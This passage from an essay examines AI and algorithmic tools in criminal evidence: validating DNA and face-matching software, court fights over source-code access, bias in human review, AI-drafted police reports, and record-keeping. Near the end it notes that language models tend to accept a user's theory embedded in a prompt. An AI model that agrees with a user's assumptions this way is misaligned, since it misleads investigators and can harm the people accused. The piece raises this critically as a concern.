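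Some forensic speech scientists think Morrison is too rigid about what counts as validation. *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists* (2023) defends an approach that tests the competence of the human expert who listens to the recordings and measures them. These scientists disagree with Morrison about how to test, but they do not claim that a good explanation makes testing unnecessary.

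The weakness of the validation-first view is that an error rate cannot show whether the input was wrong in a particular case. If a clerk uploads the wrong man's DNA profile, the software's false positive rate does not change, but the result is about someone else. Garrett and Rudin mention that officials in Broward County, Florida, apparently spent years using a score designed for parole decisions to make decisions about people awaiting trial. Even perfect validation of the score for parole would not have exposed this.

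Morrison and colleagues could reply that they require validation under the conditions of each case, which would catch many mismatches. An example from computer crime supports them. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vela and Pellicer, 2026) describes software that classifies network traffic for investigators. A model with 78 inputs scored 0.9992 out of 1 on a standard dataset. But when a real security alert supplied only 4 of those inputs, the software set the rest to zero, and the model classified an actual password-guessing attack as normal traffic. A test on real alerts would have revealed this problem without any explanation of the model, though it would not have revealed a typing error in a single file.

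An agency can sometimes find such errors without an interpretable model, because any tool can print the inputs it used, and an analyst can correct a wrong one and run the tool again. An interpretable model also shows which inputs matter most, so a lawyer with limited time knows what to check first.

The two camps also disagree less than they seem to. In *AI and Rule 702*, Garrett (2024) says that people independent of the developer should test every AI system used in criminal cases, on realistic material. Each camp has an interest in its position, since Rudin develops interpretable models and Morrison develops statistical forensic systems. For a risk score or a count of contributors, an agency can reasonably ask for both a readable model and good test results. For faces and voices, it should rely mainly on validation and keep a record of the inputs so that others can check them.

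### What explanations can do for developers

Explanations are already useful for finding faults in software. One of Vela and Pellicer's early models scored 0.984 with very few inputs, which made them suspicious. SHAP showed that the most influential input was each event's timestamp. The dataset joined recordings from separate sessions, one for each type of attack, so the model had learned when each session took place instead of what an attack looks like. Without the timestamp, the score fell to 0.662.

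This is a good argument against relying on test results alone. The model had passed its test, but the result was misleading because the training and test data shared a flaw. New data from real cases would probably have exposed the problem, but SHAP also identified the cause.

Later, Vela and Pellicer ran a version of the software on ordinary traffic from their own computer, and it classified all 111 events as attacks. Using SHAP, they found that one input counted events without adjusting for the length of the recording, so a busy computer looked like one under sustained attack. After they corrected this and two other faults, the software classified about 87% of the events as normal.

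### Better decisions or only more confidence?

It is less clear that explanations help the people who use a finished tool. Veldhuis and colleagues showed eight DNA experts at the Netherlands Forensic Institute a display of SHAP values and a counterfactual, and seven gave usable answers. Some experts trusted the model's estimate more after seeing the display for a profile it got right. For the profile with 98 alleles, which the model got wrong, two of the seven trusted the estimate less, and most wrote that they had begun to doubt it.

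Trust moved in the right direction both times, which is encouraging. But the study used only two profiles, and the researchers did not measure whether the experts counted contributors more accurately.

Studies of deepfake detectors often measure things even less closely tied to good decisions, such as users' confidence. *LayLens* (2025) describes a tool that explains in plain language why an image may be fake. Fifteen people each used it on ten manipulated images, and 80% said they felt more confident about detecting deepfakes in future. Because every image was manipulated, a user who had become suspicious of all images would have appeared to do well.

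In *XPlainVerse* (2026), raters preferred detailed machine-written explanations to human ones by 62% to 30%. In *Specialist-Generalist Fusion with Outcome-Supervised Rationales for Deepfake Detection* (2026), three experts judged the quality of a model's explanations, but only for images the model had classified correctly. Their judgments therefore do not cover the most dangerous case, in which a fluent explanation accompanies a wrong answer.

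Research on other decisions raises the concern that explanations can make users more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81, but their accuracy did not improve further. However, explanations did not change users' confidence in *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking.

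*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations in parole decisions and found that they improved fairness. But people agreed with the AI 59% of the time without the explanations and 57% with them. That difference could easily be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that the explanations made people less likely to follow the AI.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked where people looked while they considered an AI's advice on staff rotas. When the screen included an explanation, their gaze shifted towards it and away from the rota. The same could happen to a detective who reads a paragraph about why two faces match when she should be comparing the faces.

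The best counter-evidence comes from *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), which reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with an AI's help. All three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions. The researchers suggest choosing explanations that give people information they would not otherwise have used. A heat map of a suspect's eyes and nose probably does not meet that standard, but the counterfactual about two alleles does, because DNA experts know how often stray peaks occur and can combine that knowledge with what they see.

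Before an agency pays for explanations, it should give its own analysts a set of results that includes many wrong ones, and show explanations to only half of the analysts. If the analysts without explanations catch 6 of 20 wrong results, and those with explanations catch 7 but are much more confident in the 13 they missed, the explanations have probably done more harm than good.

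## Giving the defence and outside experts access

An agency can run that experiment because it owns the tool and has plenty of results to test. A defendant usually has a page or two giving a likelihood ratio from a program that only the laboratory and the vendor can run. The defence lawyer can't tell from those pages whether anything went wrong.

### Six levels of access

How much an outsider needs depends on the kind of fault. In this table, each row gives more access than the one above it:

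| What the outsider gets | A fault it can expose |
|---|---|
| Notice that someone used the tool | A witness picked the suspect from a lineup only after software had chosen him for his resemblance to the burglar |
| Version and settings | The laboratory validated one version and used a later one in the case |
| Validation data | The tests included no mixtures as faint as the one from the gun |
| Logs | The analyst ran the program five times and reported one result |
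| A working copy | The likelihood ratio falls from a million to 50 if the sample had four contributors instead of three |
| Source code or, for a learned model, its weights | The program skips a step that its manual describes |

Telling the defence that an AI tool was used takes almost no effort, and without that notice nobody asks for anything else. Settings and logs are also easy to hand over if someone kept them. In a New York trust dispute, *Matter of Weber* (2024), an expert had checked his damages calculation with Microsoft's Copilot but could not remember what he had typed, and without a log nobody could reconstruct the check. When the court tried Copilot itself, the same prompt gave a different figure each time, according to an article in the May 2026 papers of the US Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026).

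The big legal fights have been about the last row.

### The fight over TrueAllele's code

In April 2017, two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police chased and arrested Corey Pickett and another man, and found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's route. Traditional DNA analysis linked Pickett to the mask. The swabs from the guns were too poor for traditional analysis, so the state sent the data to Cybergenetics, the company behind the program TrueAllele. The program linked Pickett to the revolver and did not link the other man to anything.

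TrueAllele was new to New Jersey's courts, so the judge held a hearing on whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. Mark Perlin, its developer, testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the program's *source code* (the instructions its programmers wrote), test records, bug reports and change history.

Cybergenetics treats the code as a trade secret. It offered to let a defence expert read it on a company computer under video surveillance. The expert could take only handwritten notes and could not run the code, and any breach would carry an automatic penalty of a million dollars. The program has about 170,000 lines, and Perlin estimated that someone reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read it all.

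In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court reversed a trial judge who had denied the defence's request for the code. It ordered disclosure under a *protective order*, which limits who may see material and what they may do with it. A defendant has to show a particular need for the code. The judge then considers whether the request has a rational basis (including expert support), how specific it is, how well an order can protect the company, and anything unusual about the case.

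Eighteen other courts had refused to grant access to TrueAllele's code. The Appellate Division gave those rulings little weight because they relied on Perlin's testimony, on studies he took part in, and on one another. Perlin was an author of six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies and advised on the seventh. Upturn, a group that campaigns on technology and justice, added that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than every study the state cited. An outsider could discover that problem by comparing the version number with a list of dates, without seeing any code.

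The ruling is narrower than its language suggests. It covers only new DNA mixture software, at the hearing on whether the evidence is reliable enough to admit, and it does not bind courts outside New Jersey.

### What reviewers found in FST and STRmix

The court relied heavily on what had happened to two other DNA programs, and the two examples turn out to support different conclusions.

New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) and used it in thousands of prosecutions. The office fought to keep the code secret, but a federal judge ordered it to hand the code over, and the news organisation ProPublica later got it released to the public. Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer who examined the code for the defence, found that it did not match the method in FST's validation studies. When certain population frequencies added up to more than 0.97, the program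 dropped an entire DNA location from its calculation without alerting the user.

This matters because the program multiplies the ratios from all the places. Suppose three places give ratios of 10, 8 and 0.2:

10 × 8 × 0.2 = 16

If the program drops the third place, the result is 80. That result leaves out the evidence that pointed away from the defendant, and the analyst has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Dropping a place can also lower the total, but two computer scientists, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, told the New Jersey court that this function tended to overstate the case against defendants.

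FST had been through several validation studies, but the function may have been added to the code after one of them, in which case that study tested a different program. The medical examiner's office announced that it would phase FST out. The Appellate Division called the software unreliable, which is a strong conclusion given that the court did not state in its opinion how many past results the function changed or by how much.

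STRmix is a weaker example for the defence. In 2015, authorities in Queensland, Australia, confirmed that a coding error present since 2012 had affected DNA evidence in criminal cases. According to Heimdahl and Matthews, the error affected sixty cases, and laboratories had to issue new likelihood ratios in 24 of them. The court wrote that the program "produced false results in sixty cases", but in a footnote it quoted a newspaper report that the ratios in the original and new statements appeared to be the same.

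The court also contradicted itself about how the errors were found. Early in the opinion, it says analysts discovered them after STRmix had to reveal its code. Later, it accepts the state's point that testing had found them first. Two weeks after the ruling, STRmix (2021) stated that the briefs in the case contained some incorrect claims about its software.

Adams also reviewed STRmix's code, and says he found potential problems that he could not have learned about any other way. So the history of STRmix shows that ordinary testing can catch serious programming errors, but not that code review is useless.

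### Does testing make the code unnecessary?

The weakest of developers' three main arguments for keeping code closed is that disclosure would destroy a trade secret. The commercial worry is real, since Perlin says at least ten other groups have developed similar software. But companies that sue each other over software routinely hand over source code under protective orders. A model order from a federal court in California, which handles some of the country's most valuable patent cases, lets experts print portions of the code and sets no automatic fine. Pickett's lawyers proposed to bar anyone with a commercial interest in a competing product from seeing the code. A rival would be unlikely to get the code under those terms unless someone broke a court order.

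Developers also say that reading the code takes too long to be useful, with an estimate of eight and a half years for 170,000 lines. But a reviewer wouldn't need to read every line. They would look for the part that handles missing alleles, compare it with the published method, and run it on difficult samples. The estimate is therefore a reason to let the expert run and search the code, and the court treated it as one.

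The third argument, which is much stronger, is that nobody needs to examine the code if a program gives well-calibrated answers on hundreds of known mixtures. Perfect code can still implement a bad statistical model, and only testing will reveal that. The court replied that a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with, so examining the code is the closest substitute. The court overstated the problem, since a tester can still check calibration across many samples.

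But there are faults that tests are likely to miss. Heimdahl and Matthews point out that software can work correctly on every sample in a study and fail on a slightly different one. The function in FST is a good example because it did nothing until a number passed 0.97. Suppose a hidden rule like that affects one mixture in 500. The probability that a study of 100 mixtures never triggers it is:

0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

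The study would miss the rule about four times in five, but a reviewer who reached the right line of code could see it immediately. Code review is also more valuable when the program reports ratios too large to check by counting errors, because reviewers can at least tell whether the program does the calculation its developers describe.

Code review and testing therefore catch different faults. In 2016 PCAST called for independent evaluation of whether a program's methods are valid and whether the software carries them out correctly, and the New Jersey court thought the second question required examining the code. In a single case, though, an expert with limited time will often learn more from a working copy of the program. Perlin and his co-authors reran STRmix and learned how much its threshold mattered in the California drug case, without reading the code.

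Cybergenetics lets people test TrueAllele online without buying it, which is more than many vendors offer. A defence expert should still ask whether the online version is the one used in the case, and whether the company can see what she is testing.

### Research licences

A *research licence* lets outside scientists run a vendor's software on their own material without buying it for casework. Andrea Roth, the law professor who had the original idea for a proposed federal rule on machine-generated evidence, wants judges to ask whether the parties can get such licences, and whether the owner has disclosed how and why the process works in about as much detail as a human expert would have to.

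Unlike litigation, licences let scientists find a fault before anyone's liberty depends on the result. The scientists can also run thousands of samples, whereas a defence expert may have time for only a few dozen.

Contracts kept Chandra and colleagues from linking scores to named deepfake detectors. Research published under such terms is little help to a defendant who wants to know about the product used against him. A useful licence would let researchers publish what they find, including the version number, without the vendor's approval.

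### When the tool only supplied a lead

Pickett got access because prosecutors wanted to present TrueAllele's result to a jury. A face search is harder to challenge because the prosecution may never mention it.

The same New Jersey court dealt with this problem in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). New York police had run a face search on an image from an armed robbery investigation. The search returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match, and witnesses then picked him from photographs. The trial judge refused his lawyers' request for details of the search. The appeals court reversed that decision and required disclosure of information about the software and how police had used it, such as its error rates and any changes to the image.

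This is the right approach because mistakes in a face search carry over into a lineup built on it. If the analyst brightened the image and filled in a blurred jaw, the software searched for a face she had partly invented. The candidate list also shows the lawyer who else resembled the robber, so the lawyer can ask what police did to rule those people out.

Courts do not always allow inspection. In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), a defendant in California claimed that some wiretap recordings were altered or made with AI, and asked to inspect the original recording equipment. The federal court refused, reasoning that the government could authenticate the recordings and that he could take his claim to the jury. But a jury cannot easily judge such a claim if the defence has had no chance to investigate it.

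### Code says little about a learned model

Programmers wrote FST's rule about 0.97, so a reviewer could find it in the code. In a modern face matcher, millions of numbers called *weights* determine what the model responds to, and these are set by training rather than written by programmers.

A toy matcher shows the difference. Its code is one line, which scores two photographs on how similar the faces are and how similar the lighting is:

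score = (a × face similarity) + (b × lighting similarity)

Suppose photographs of two different men, taken in the same room, have a face similarity of 0.3 and a lighting similarity of 0.9. If training sets the face weight *a* to 0.9 and the lighting weight *b* to 0.1, the score is 0.36. If it reverses the weights, the score is 0.84, and the software might report a match because the lighting is similar. The code is identical in both cases, so reviewing it would not reveal the fault.

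Reading the weights would work in this toy example, but nobody can read millions of weights and see that a model confuses Black women with one another. A lawyer's comment to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules cites a new reference manual for judges, which suggests asking how an AI system "has been weighted". A vendor could answer by printing out the weights, but that wouldn't help the judge understand the system.

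The weights are useful because they let an expert run the same model as many times as she likes, without the vendor watching or changing anything. She could take 500 photographs of known people, degrade them to the quality of the burglary footage, and count how often the model picks the wrong person. If the vendor won't release the weights, a sealed working copy of the same version would serve most of these purposes. Police may also have to run some searches for her, since she can't take a gallery of custody photographs away with her.

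Records of the training data can show that it included few people of the defendant's age or ethnic group, or that the vendor tested the model on photographs already used to train it. The expert may not need the photographs themselves, because a list of sources, dates and numbers of people would often be enough.

The ordinary code around the model is still worth examining, because a mistake in the part that crops or resizes a face can spoil the result before the model runs.

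### What federal defenders and prosecutors want

Draft federal Rule 707 would apply the reliability test for expert testimony to some machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. By July 2026 it had gone back for revision and was not yet in force, according to LexBlog's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026).

Nicole Owens, who runs the federal defender office in Idaho, supported the draft rule in a letter to the committee. She complained about secret training data and undisclosed validation, but she requested no specific access and wrote that the rule "does not mandate disclosure of proprietary source code". Under the rule, a judge would have to decide whether there is enough information to assess the tool's reliability. A vendor could still withhold information, but the prosecution might then be unable to use the tool's result.

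That could work well for tools whose results prosecutors want to present, because it gives them a reason to demand openness from vendors before they buy, but it would not help someone like Arteaga. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers went further than Owens and strongly recommended that any rule include provisions on discovery, the process through which each side gets material from the other. In U.S. Courts' *Jan 29 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet*, a witness asks whether the draft would require turning over all the source code, so the draft evidently left this unclear.

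The Justice Department opposes the rule. It cast the only dissenting vote when the committee considered the draft in 2025, according to the National Law Review. In its letter, the department says that giving opponents access to a program for independent validation "is not a workable concept in forensic science". It argues that each laboratory validates a tool for its own staff, instruments and purposes, so a general test by a university would be meaningless. It also warns that a party may be unable to produce the training data for another company's tool.

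The department is right that results from one laboratory may not carry over to another. That is a reason to let the defence expert test the tool with the laboratory's own settings and data, rather than bar her from testing it. A general test can also expose errors in the shared software, as the history of STRmix shows.

The department also claims in its letter that machine learning outputs can never be perfectly replicated because the machine learns continuously. This is wrong for any tool whose version the laboratory has frozen, which it should do before validating the tool.

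### Who can afford to look?

A right to inspect a program is of little use to a defendant who can't pay an expert to do it. At Perlin's reading speed, an expert would need 17,000 hours to read TrueAllele's code, which would cost $5.1 million at a hypothetical rate of $300 an hour. A focused review of 150 hours would still cost $45,000, far more than most defendants have.

A defendant may have to pay an expert to help argue for access before the expert can see any code. In an earlier New Jersey case about software that compares marks on bullets, the appeals court set aside an order to disclose the algorithms because the defence had offered nothing concrete to show why it needed them. Pickett succeeded largely because Adams wrote a 24-page declaration explaining what he needed and why.

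Pickett also had a public defender prepared to fight for well over a year, and outside support from civil liberties groups, computer scientists and a Harvard law clinic. Very few defendants will get that kind of help. Experts are scarce and expensive. Adams had already reviewed FST and STRmix before he asked to see TrueAllele, and few cases can be checked if the work depends so much on one engineer.

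The Justice Department told the committee that very few litigants can afford to hire an expert as a backup. It was worried for parties who want to introduce machine-generated evidence, but the point applies even more to the people the evidence is used against.

Sharing expert reviews between cases would help. Protective orders usually confine what an expert learns to one case, and even the order that Pickett's lawyers proposed would have done so. The next defendant has to pay for the same review. A court could protect the code while allowing the expert to publish any fault she finds, or at least to tell other defendants whose results the fault may have affected.

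Better still, governments could pay for a public, independent review of each major version of a tool and give defence lawyers the findings. This would also help prosecutors, since the department complains that a laboratory can win a challenge to a tool and face the same challenge in the next case. The defence would still need some money for an expert to check whether the analyst used the right settings in a particular case, but she could spend her 150 hours on the defendant's sample instead of the vendor's code.

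## Human review, records and responsibility

Most defendants will never have an expert like that, so the only person who checks a tool's result is usually the examiner or detective who received it. This check is a safeguard only if that person would notice when the result is wrong. Police and vendors often present it as a safeguard on the grounds that the software only makes suggestions and a human makes the decision.

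Two tendencies make human review less reliable. *Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when they should check it. *Contextual bias* occurs when irrelevant information changes how someone judges a comparison, as when an examiner finds two fingerprints more alike after hearing that the suspect confessed. Even honest, careful people are prone to both and usually don't notice.

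### Fingerprint examiners and ranked lists

Police fingerprint systems compare a mark from a crime scene with stored prints and return a ranked list of candidates, as face searches do. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) tested how the ranking affected 23 qualified examiners who believed they were doing ordinary casework.

Each examiner received 160 marks of medium or low quality, each with a list of 10 or 20 candidate prints, and had to compare the mark with every candidate. About half of the lists contained the right print, which the researchers had placed at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom.

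The examiners missed the matching print in 502 of 1,832 comparisons (27%), either by ruling it out or by calling the comparison inconclusive. Its position in the list made little difference overall, with a miss rate of 26.2% when it was at the top and 26.3% when it was at the bottom. But examiners spent longer on a print when it came first, and when they worked quickly they were more likely to miss a matching print lower down.

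They also made 49 false identifications. In 37 of these, the examiner had declared at least two matches on the same list, which suggests a misclick. The other 12 amount to about one for every 300 of the 3,680 lists. This is a more useful figure than their share of all comparisons (0.02%), because each search involves a whole list. The rate may be higher in real casework, because the researchers drew their candidates from only about 3,000 people. The remarkably similar print that led to a wrong identification after the Madrid train bombings came from a search of tens of millions of prints.

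The false identifications clustered in the first two positions. Dror and Wertheim attribute this to the ranking, but the software puts the most similar prints first, so the resemblance itself may have misled the examiners. A second experiment included shuffled lists, and false identifications again clustered near the top, which supports their view. But there were only 31 false identifications, and in a third experiment the position of the right print had no significant effect on how long examiners spent on it. The study is therefore much better evidence that human reviewers miss a lot than that ranking causes false matches.

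### Faces, scores and criminal records

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 members of the public to act as facial examiners. Each compared a picture of a robber with three candidates that a face search had supposedly returned, none of whom was the robber.

In one task, participants saw each candidate face with a confidence score of 98, 90 or 84, which the researchers had assigned at random. On a seven-point scale of similarity, they rated the face with the highest score 4.21 on average and the face with the lowest score 3.20. Yet the scores did not affect which face they picked, since each received about a third of the choices.

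In the other task, the researchers attached random personal details to the faces. The candidate with supposed convictions for similar crimes received 51% of the choices, compared with 26% for one who was supposedly in prison at the time and 23% for one who had served in the Coast Guard. The detective in the warehouse case may have made the same mistake when she picked the candidate with a record.

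This experiment has serious limits. The participants had no training, and only 21 of them passed an attention check. All the faces in the first task were white and all those in the second were Black, so the study can't show whether personal details are more misleading than scores or whether the second comparison was harder.

There is little evidence that trained examiners resist these influences better. Stewart and Kukucka cite a study in which misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators as much as it did students. In another, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

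Context may make examiners' decisions more accurate, as some of them argue, but it also makes other people likely to count the same fact twice. Suppose a careful comparison of two faces gives a likelihood ratio of 10, and the candidate's address near the crime contributes a factor of 5, for a combined ratio of 50. If the examiner lets the address influence her comparison and reports 50, a detective who then allows for the address himself will reach 250, and neither of them will know that it was counted twice.

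### A procedure for independent review

A laboratory can organise the work so that the examiner's answer is really her own. Stewart and Kukucka recommend an approach called linear sequential unmasking, in which examiners never see irrelevant information and see relevant but biasing information as late as possible. For a face search, it could work like this:

1. Before she opens the candidate list, the examiner studies the probe image and writes down which features are clear enough to compare. Otherwise she may read the first candidate's jaw into a blurred one.
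2. The software shows her the candidates one at a time, in random order, without scores, names or criminal records.
3. Among them are a few people who cannot be the culprit, such as lookalikes who died before the crime.
4. She records a decision on each candidate, and only then sees the scores and ranks. She may change her mind, but both decisions stay on file, with her reason.
5. A second examiner repeats the comparison without knowing the first one's answer.

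Hiding the rank often deprives examiners of useful information. In the British test, the right person ranked first in nearly every search for someone who was in the gallery. Dror and Wertheim thought it was too early to recommend shuffled lists, since nobody had measured what examiners would lose without the ranking. Revealing the rank after the examiner's first decision seems a good compromise.

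The known innocents let a laboratory count errors, which it normally can't do in casework. Suppose a laboratory adds 5 of them to each list of 20 candidates, and over a year its examiners wrongly pick 6. If the other wrong candidates are about as easy to pick by mistake, and there are four times as many, the examiners have probably also picked about 24 innocent people whom the laboratory did not add. The laboratory has to choose close lookalikes, or it will underestimate its errors.

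The second examiner should also receive some comparisons that the first one ruled out or found inconclusive. If the laboratory sends her only identifications, she knows the first examiner's conclusion before she starts. Checking the exclusions would also catch some missed matches, and Dror and Wertheim's results suggest that examiners miss many. A small office where everyone knows about every case could exchange files with another force.

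### How much should the conclusion depend on the software?

Human reviewers can also overrule a tool that is right. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022), people who compared faces with help from a simulated recognition system did better than without it, but worse than the system alone. They often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs that people usually find easy, and they overruled many of its correct decisions. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) found that a real, highly accurate system helped people with rare mismatches but could also bias them.

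An agency therefore has to decide how much weight the software gets, and "a human decides" doesn't settle that. Swofford and Champod (2021), in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, describe six levels for fields such as fingerprint comparison. In this table the levels are theirs, and the last column applies a simple rule, that people should answer for what they were in a position to check:

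| Level | Main basis for the conclusion | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No algorithm | The examiner's judgement | The examiner, and the laboratory that found her competent |
| 1: Algorithm assistance | Her judgement, formed before she sees the output | The same people |
| 2: Algorithm quality control | Her judgement, with a larger role for the software as a check | The examiner, including for how she resolved any conflict |
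| 3: Algorithm-informed evaluation | The software's output, with some influence from the examiner | The laboratory for validation, the examiner for the inputs and her own contribution |
| 4: Algorithm-dominated evaluation | The software's output, with less influence from her | Mainly the laboratory and the vendor, but the examiner for the inputs |
| 5: Algorithm only | The software's output | The manager who approved this use, and the vendor |

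At levels 1 and 2, the examiner forms her opinion before she sees the software's output. A face search that shows her its scores fails that condition, even if the agency calls it mere assistance. DNA mixture software belongs at level 3 or above, because nobody can work out a likelihood ratio of a billion by judgement.

Swofford and Champod also want laboratories to have written rules for cases where an examiner's conclusion conflicts with the software's output. Without such rules, an examiner can cite the output when it supports her conclusion and dismiss it when it doesn't.

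They expect examiners to resist algorithms, as doctors and psychologists have done. They cite a review of 136 studies in which statistical predictions were on average about 10% more accurate than clinicians' predictions. This is a good reason to give software more weight where tests show that it outperforms examiners. But an average over medicine, psychology and parole is weak evidence of how well software analyzes blurred security footage. A human reviewer may also still notice mistakes such as the wrong file being uploaded.

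### AI-drafted police reports

Human review is particularly difficult for police reports drafted by AI, because the reviewer is also the witness. Software transcribes the officer's body-camera audio, and a language model writes a narrative from the transcript. The officer then corrects and signs the narrative.

Errors can enter at each step. The transcript may attribute one person's words to another, and the model may turn a half-heard remark into a firm statement. A draft based on audio can also omit anything that nobody mentioned, such as where the burglar's phone was lying. The officer reads a fluent account of the incident before she starts to check it, and this may influence what she remembers. Like a face examiner, she could guard against this by dictating a short account of her own before she opens the draft.

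Departments buy these tools largely to save time, but Fradella and White report that studies have found no time savings, and a trial in New Hampshire had the same result. Careful checking may take about as long as writing, which would explain this. A department that does save a lot of time should ask whether its officers still compare the draft with the recording.

Critics have also objected that nobody could tell afterwards which parts of a report came from the AI and which from the officer. EFF, a digital rights group, claimed that the technology is "deliberately built to obscure" the difference. Suppose a report states that a man reached for his waistband, and the video doesn't show it. Either the officer added that sentence, in which case it is her evidence and a lawyer can question her about it, or the model invented it and she missed the error. Without the first draft, she can blame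 the software for any false statement, and nobody can check whether the software wrote it.

California addressed this problem in a law known as SB 524, which the governor signed on 10 October 2025. It requires a written disclosure on every page of a report produced with AI, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. The officer must sign the report to verify that its facts are correct. The text of the law, as published by Counsel Stack, adds three rules about records:

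- The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report.
- It must keep an audit trail for the same period, which identifies who used the AI and which video and audio footage went into the report.
- Only the official report counts as the officer's statement, so a draft does not.

The last rule is fair to officers, because a sentence that a model wrote and the officer deleted was never part of her account, though a lawyer can presumably still ask why she deleted it.

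The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the bill. Its director, Kate Chatfield, argued in a California State Senate press release that police narratives too often "become the default truth". The final version is weaker than she might have wanted because amendments narrowed the audit trail, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025). *Penal Code section 13663* (Public.Law) defines the first draft as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". A lawyer can compare that text with the signed report to see what changed. But the law does not expressly require the agency to record which version of the software it used or to keep the drafts in between. The two documents alone won't show whether a sergeant rewrote a paragraph before the officer signed.

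### What a usable record contains

A record should allow someone who wasn't there to work out what happened. The following items would be enough for most tools:

| Item | A question it answers |
|---|---|
| Hash of the input, a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file does | Did the software search the original image or a brightened copy? |
| Software version and settings | Had the laboratory validated this version at this threshold? |
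| Full prompt, for a language model | Did the detective ask only for evidence against the suspect? |
| Complete output before any edits | Did the draft mention a gun? |
| Edits, with names and times | Who added the gun? |
| Reviewer, and her decision before and after she saw the result | Did she first rule this man out? |

*Governing Algorithmic Evidence* (Afroze, 2026) proposes a similar audit trail as a condition for using AI results in court. For language models, the trail would also include the settings that control randomness. The same prompt can produce different text each time, so the saved output may be the only copy.

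Her proposal is less strict for investigative leads, requiring the full audit trail only if someone later relies on the result as proof. This is impractical because nobody can log a search a year after it took place. An agency that might need the record has to create it at the time of the search. Since software can do this automatically, there is little reason to exempt leads.

### Who answers for a wrong result

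Suppose the DNA result in the warehouse case turns out to be wrong. If the program skipped a step that its manual describes, the vendor is at fault. If the laboratory installed an update without testing it, its managers are at fault. The examiner is responsible if she entered three contributors despite clear signs of a fourth, and the prosecutor is responsible if he told the jury the wrong meaning of the likelihood ratio. Often several of them share the blame, and each can then blame the others.

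Afroze would require a qualified expert to sign a declaration that the result falls within the tool's tested limits, that she ignored no warnings and that she has assessed its reliability herself. She would also accept professional and legal responsibility for the result. This gives the defence a person to cross-examine, but it could make an analyst answer for code that the vendor won't let her see. Afroze would have the court exclude the result if the vendor withholds what the analyst needs. That should work for evidence at trial, but it gives vendors no reason to cooperate when their tools only supply leads. Agencies could deal with that in their contracts by requiring vendors to report every serious fault to all their customers.

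England and Wales divide responsibility between individuals and organisations. The statutory forensic code requires an organisation to name a senior accountable individual, who answers for how it manages the risks of its forensic work. This matters because a senior manager can refuse an update or hire a second reviewer, which an examiner usually can't do.

According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance *Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 and the Forensic Science Regulator’s Code*, written for the first version of the code, experts must declare whether they complied with that code. An expert who did not comply must explain in an annex what reduces the risk of error, including the competence of the people involved and the validity of the method. The rules also apply to defence experts.

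A breach does not automatically make evidence inadmissible, but a court may take it into account. If the Regulator believes someone's work creates a substantial risk to an investigation or trial, he can order changes and ban the work until they are complete. Prosecutors have to consider whether to tell the defence about an investigation by the Regulator. However, under the guidance they can normally rely on an expert's declaration, so they are unlikely to discover a fault that the expert hasn't noticed.

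### Finding and reopening past cases

When someone finds a fault, the agency needs to know which old cases it affected. Suppose a vendor announces that one version of its DNA program mishandled mixtures of DNA from four people. A laboratory that recorded the program version and number of contributors for each case can search its 4,000 past cases, find the 900 that used that version, and rerun the 70 of those with four contributors on a corrected version. If it had recorded only the final likelihood ratios, it would have to open every file and might still not know which version it had used.

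The review should include guilty pleas, because a defendant may have pleaded guilty after hearing that the DNA evidence against him was overwhelming. The laboratory should send both sides the old and new results even if it thinks the difference is unimportant, because its importance depends on other evidence that the laboratory may never have seen. A court may then have to decide whether the conviction can stand. Someone independent of the laboratory should check the review, since the laboratory's staff have an interest in finding that little went wrong.

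Agencies also have to keep the records long enough. California requires a department to keep the first draft only as long as it keeps the official report, so a department that destroys its reports after a few years can destroy the drafts too, even if someone is still in prison because of those reports.

Investigative leads are the hardest to trace because the case file may not mention them. Even the audit Detroit agreed to requires knowing which arrests followed a face search. An agency should therefore log a case number with every search and record any arrest that followed.

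## Using general-purpose language models in casework

A laboratory cannot validate a general-purpose language model for every task at once, because the task depends on what the detective types in. Face search software, by contrast, performs the same task every time, so the log of a search needs little more than an image, a version number and a threshold.

### No fixed task

The *prompt*, the instruction the user types, is in effect part of the method. Asking "What did he do in the warehouse?" instead of "Where was he that night?" assumes that he was there, and a model may accept that assumption because models tend to agree with a user's theory. Neutral changes in wording can also affect the results. A model asked for "threats" may miss a message that it would find if asked for "anything that might have frightened her". A laboratory that has tested one prompt therefore can't assume that the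 results hold for another.

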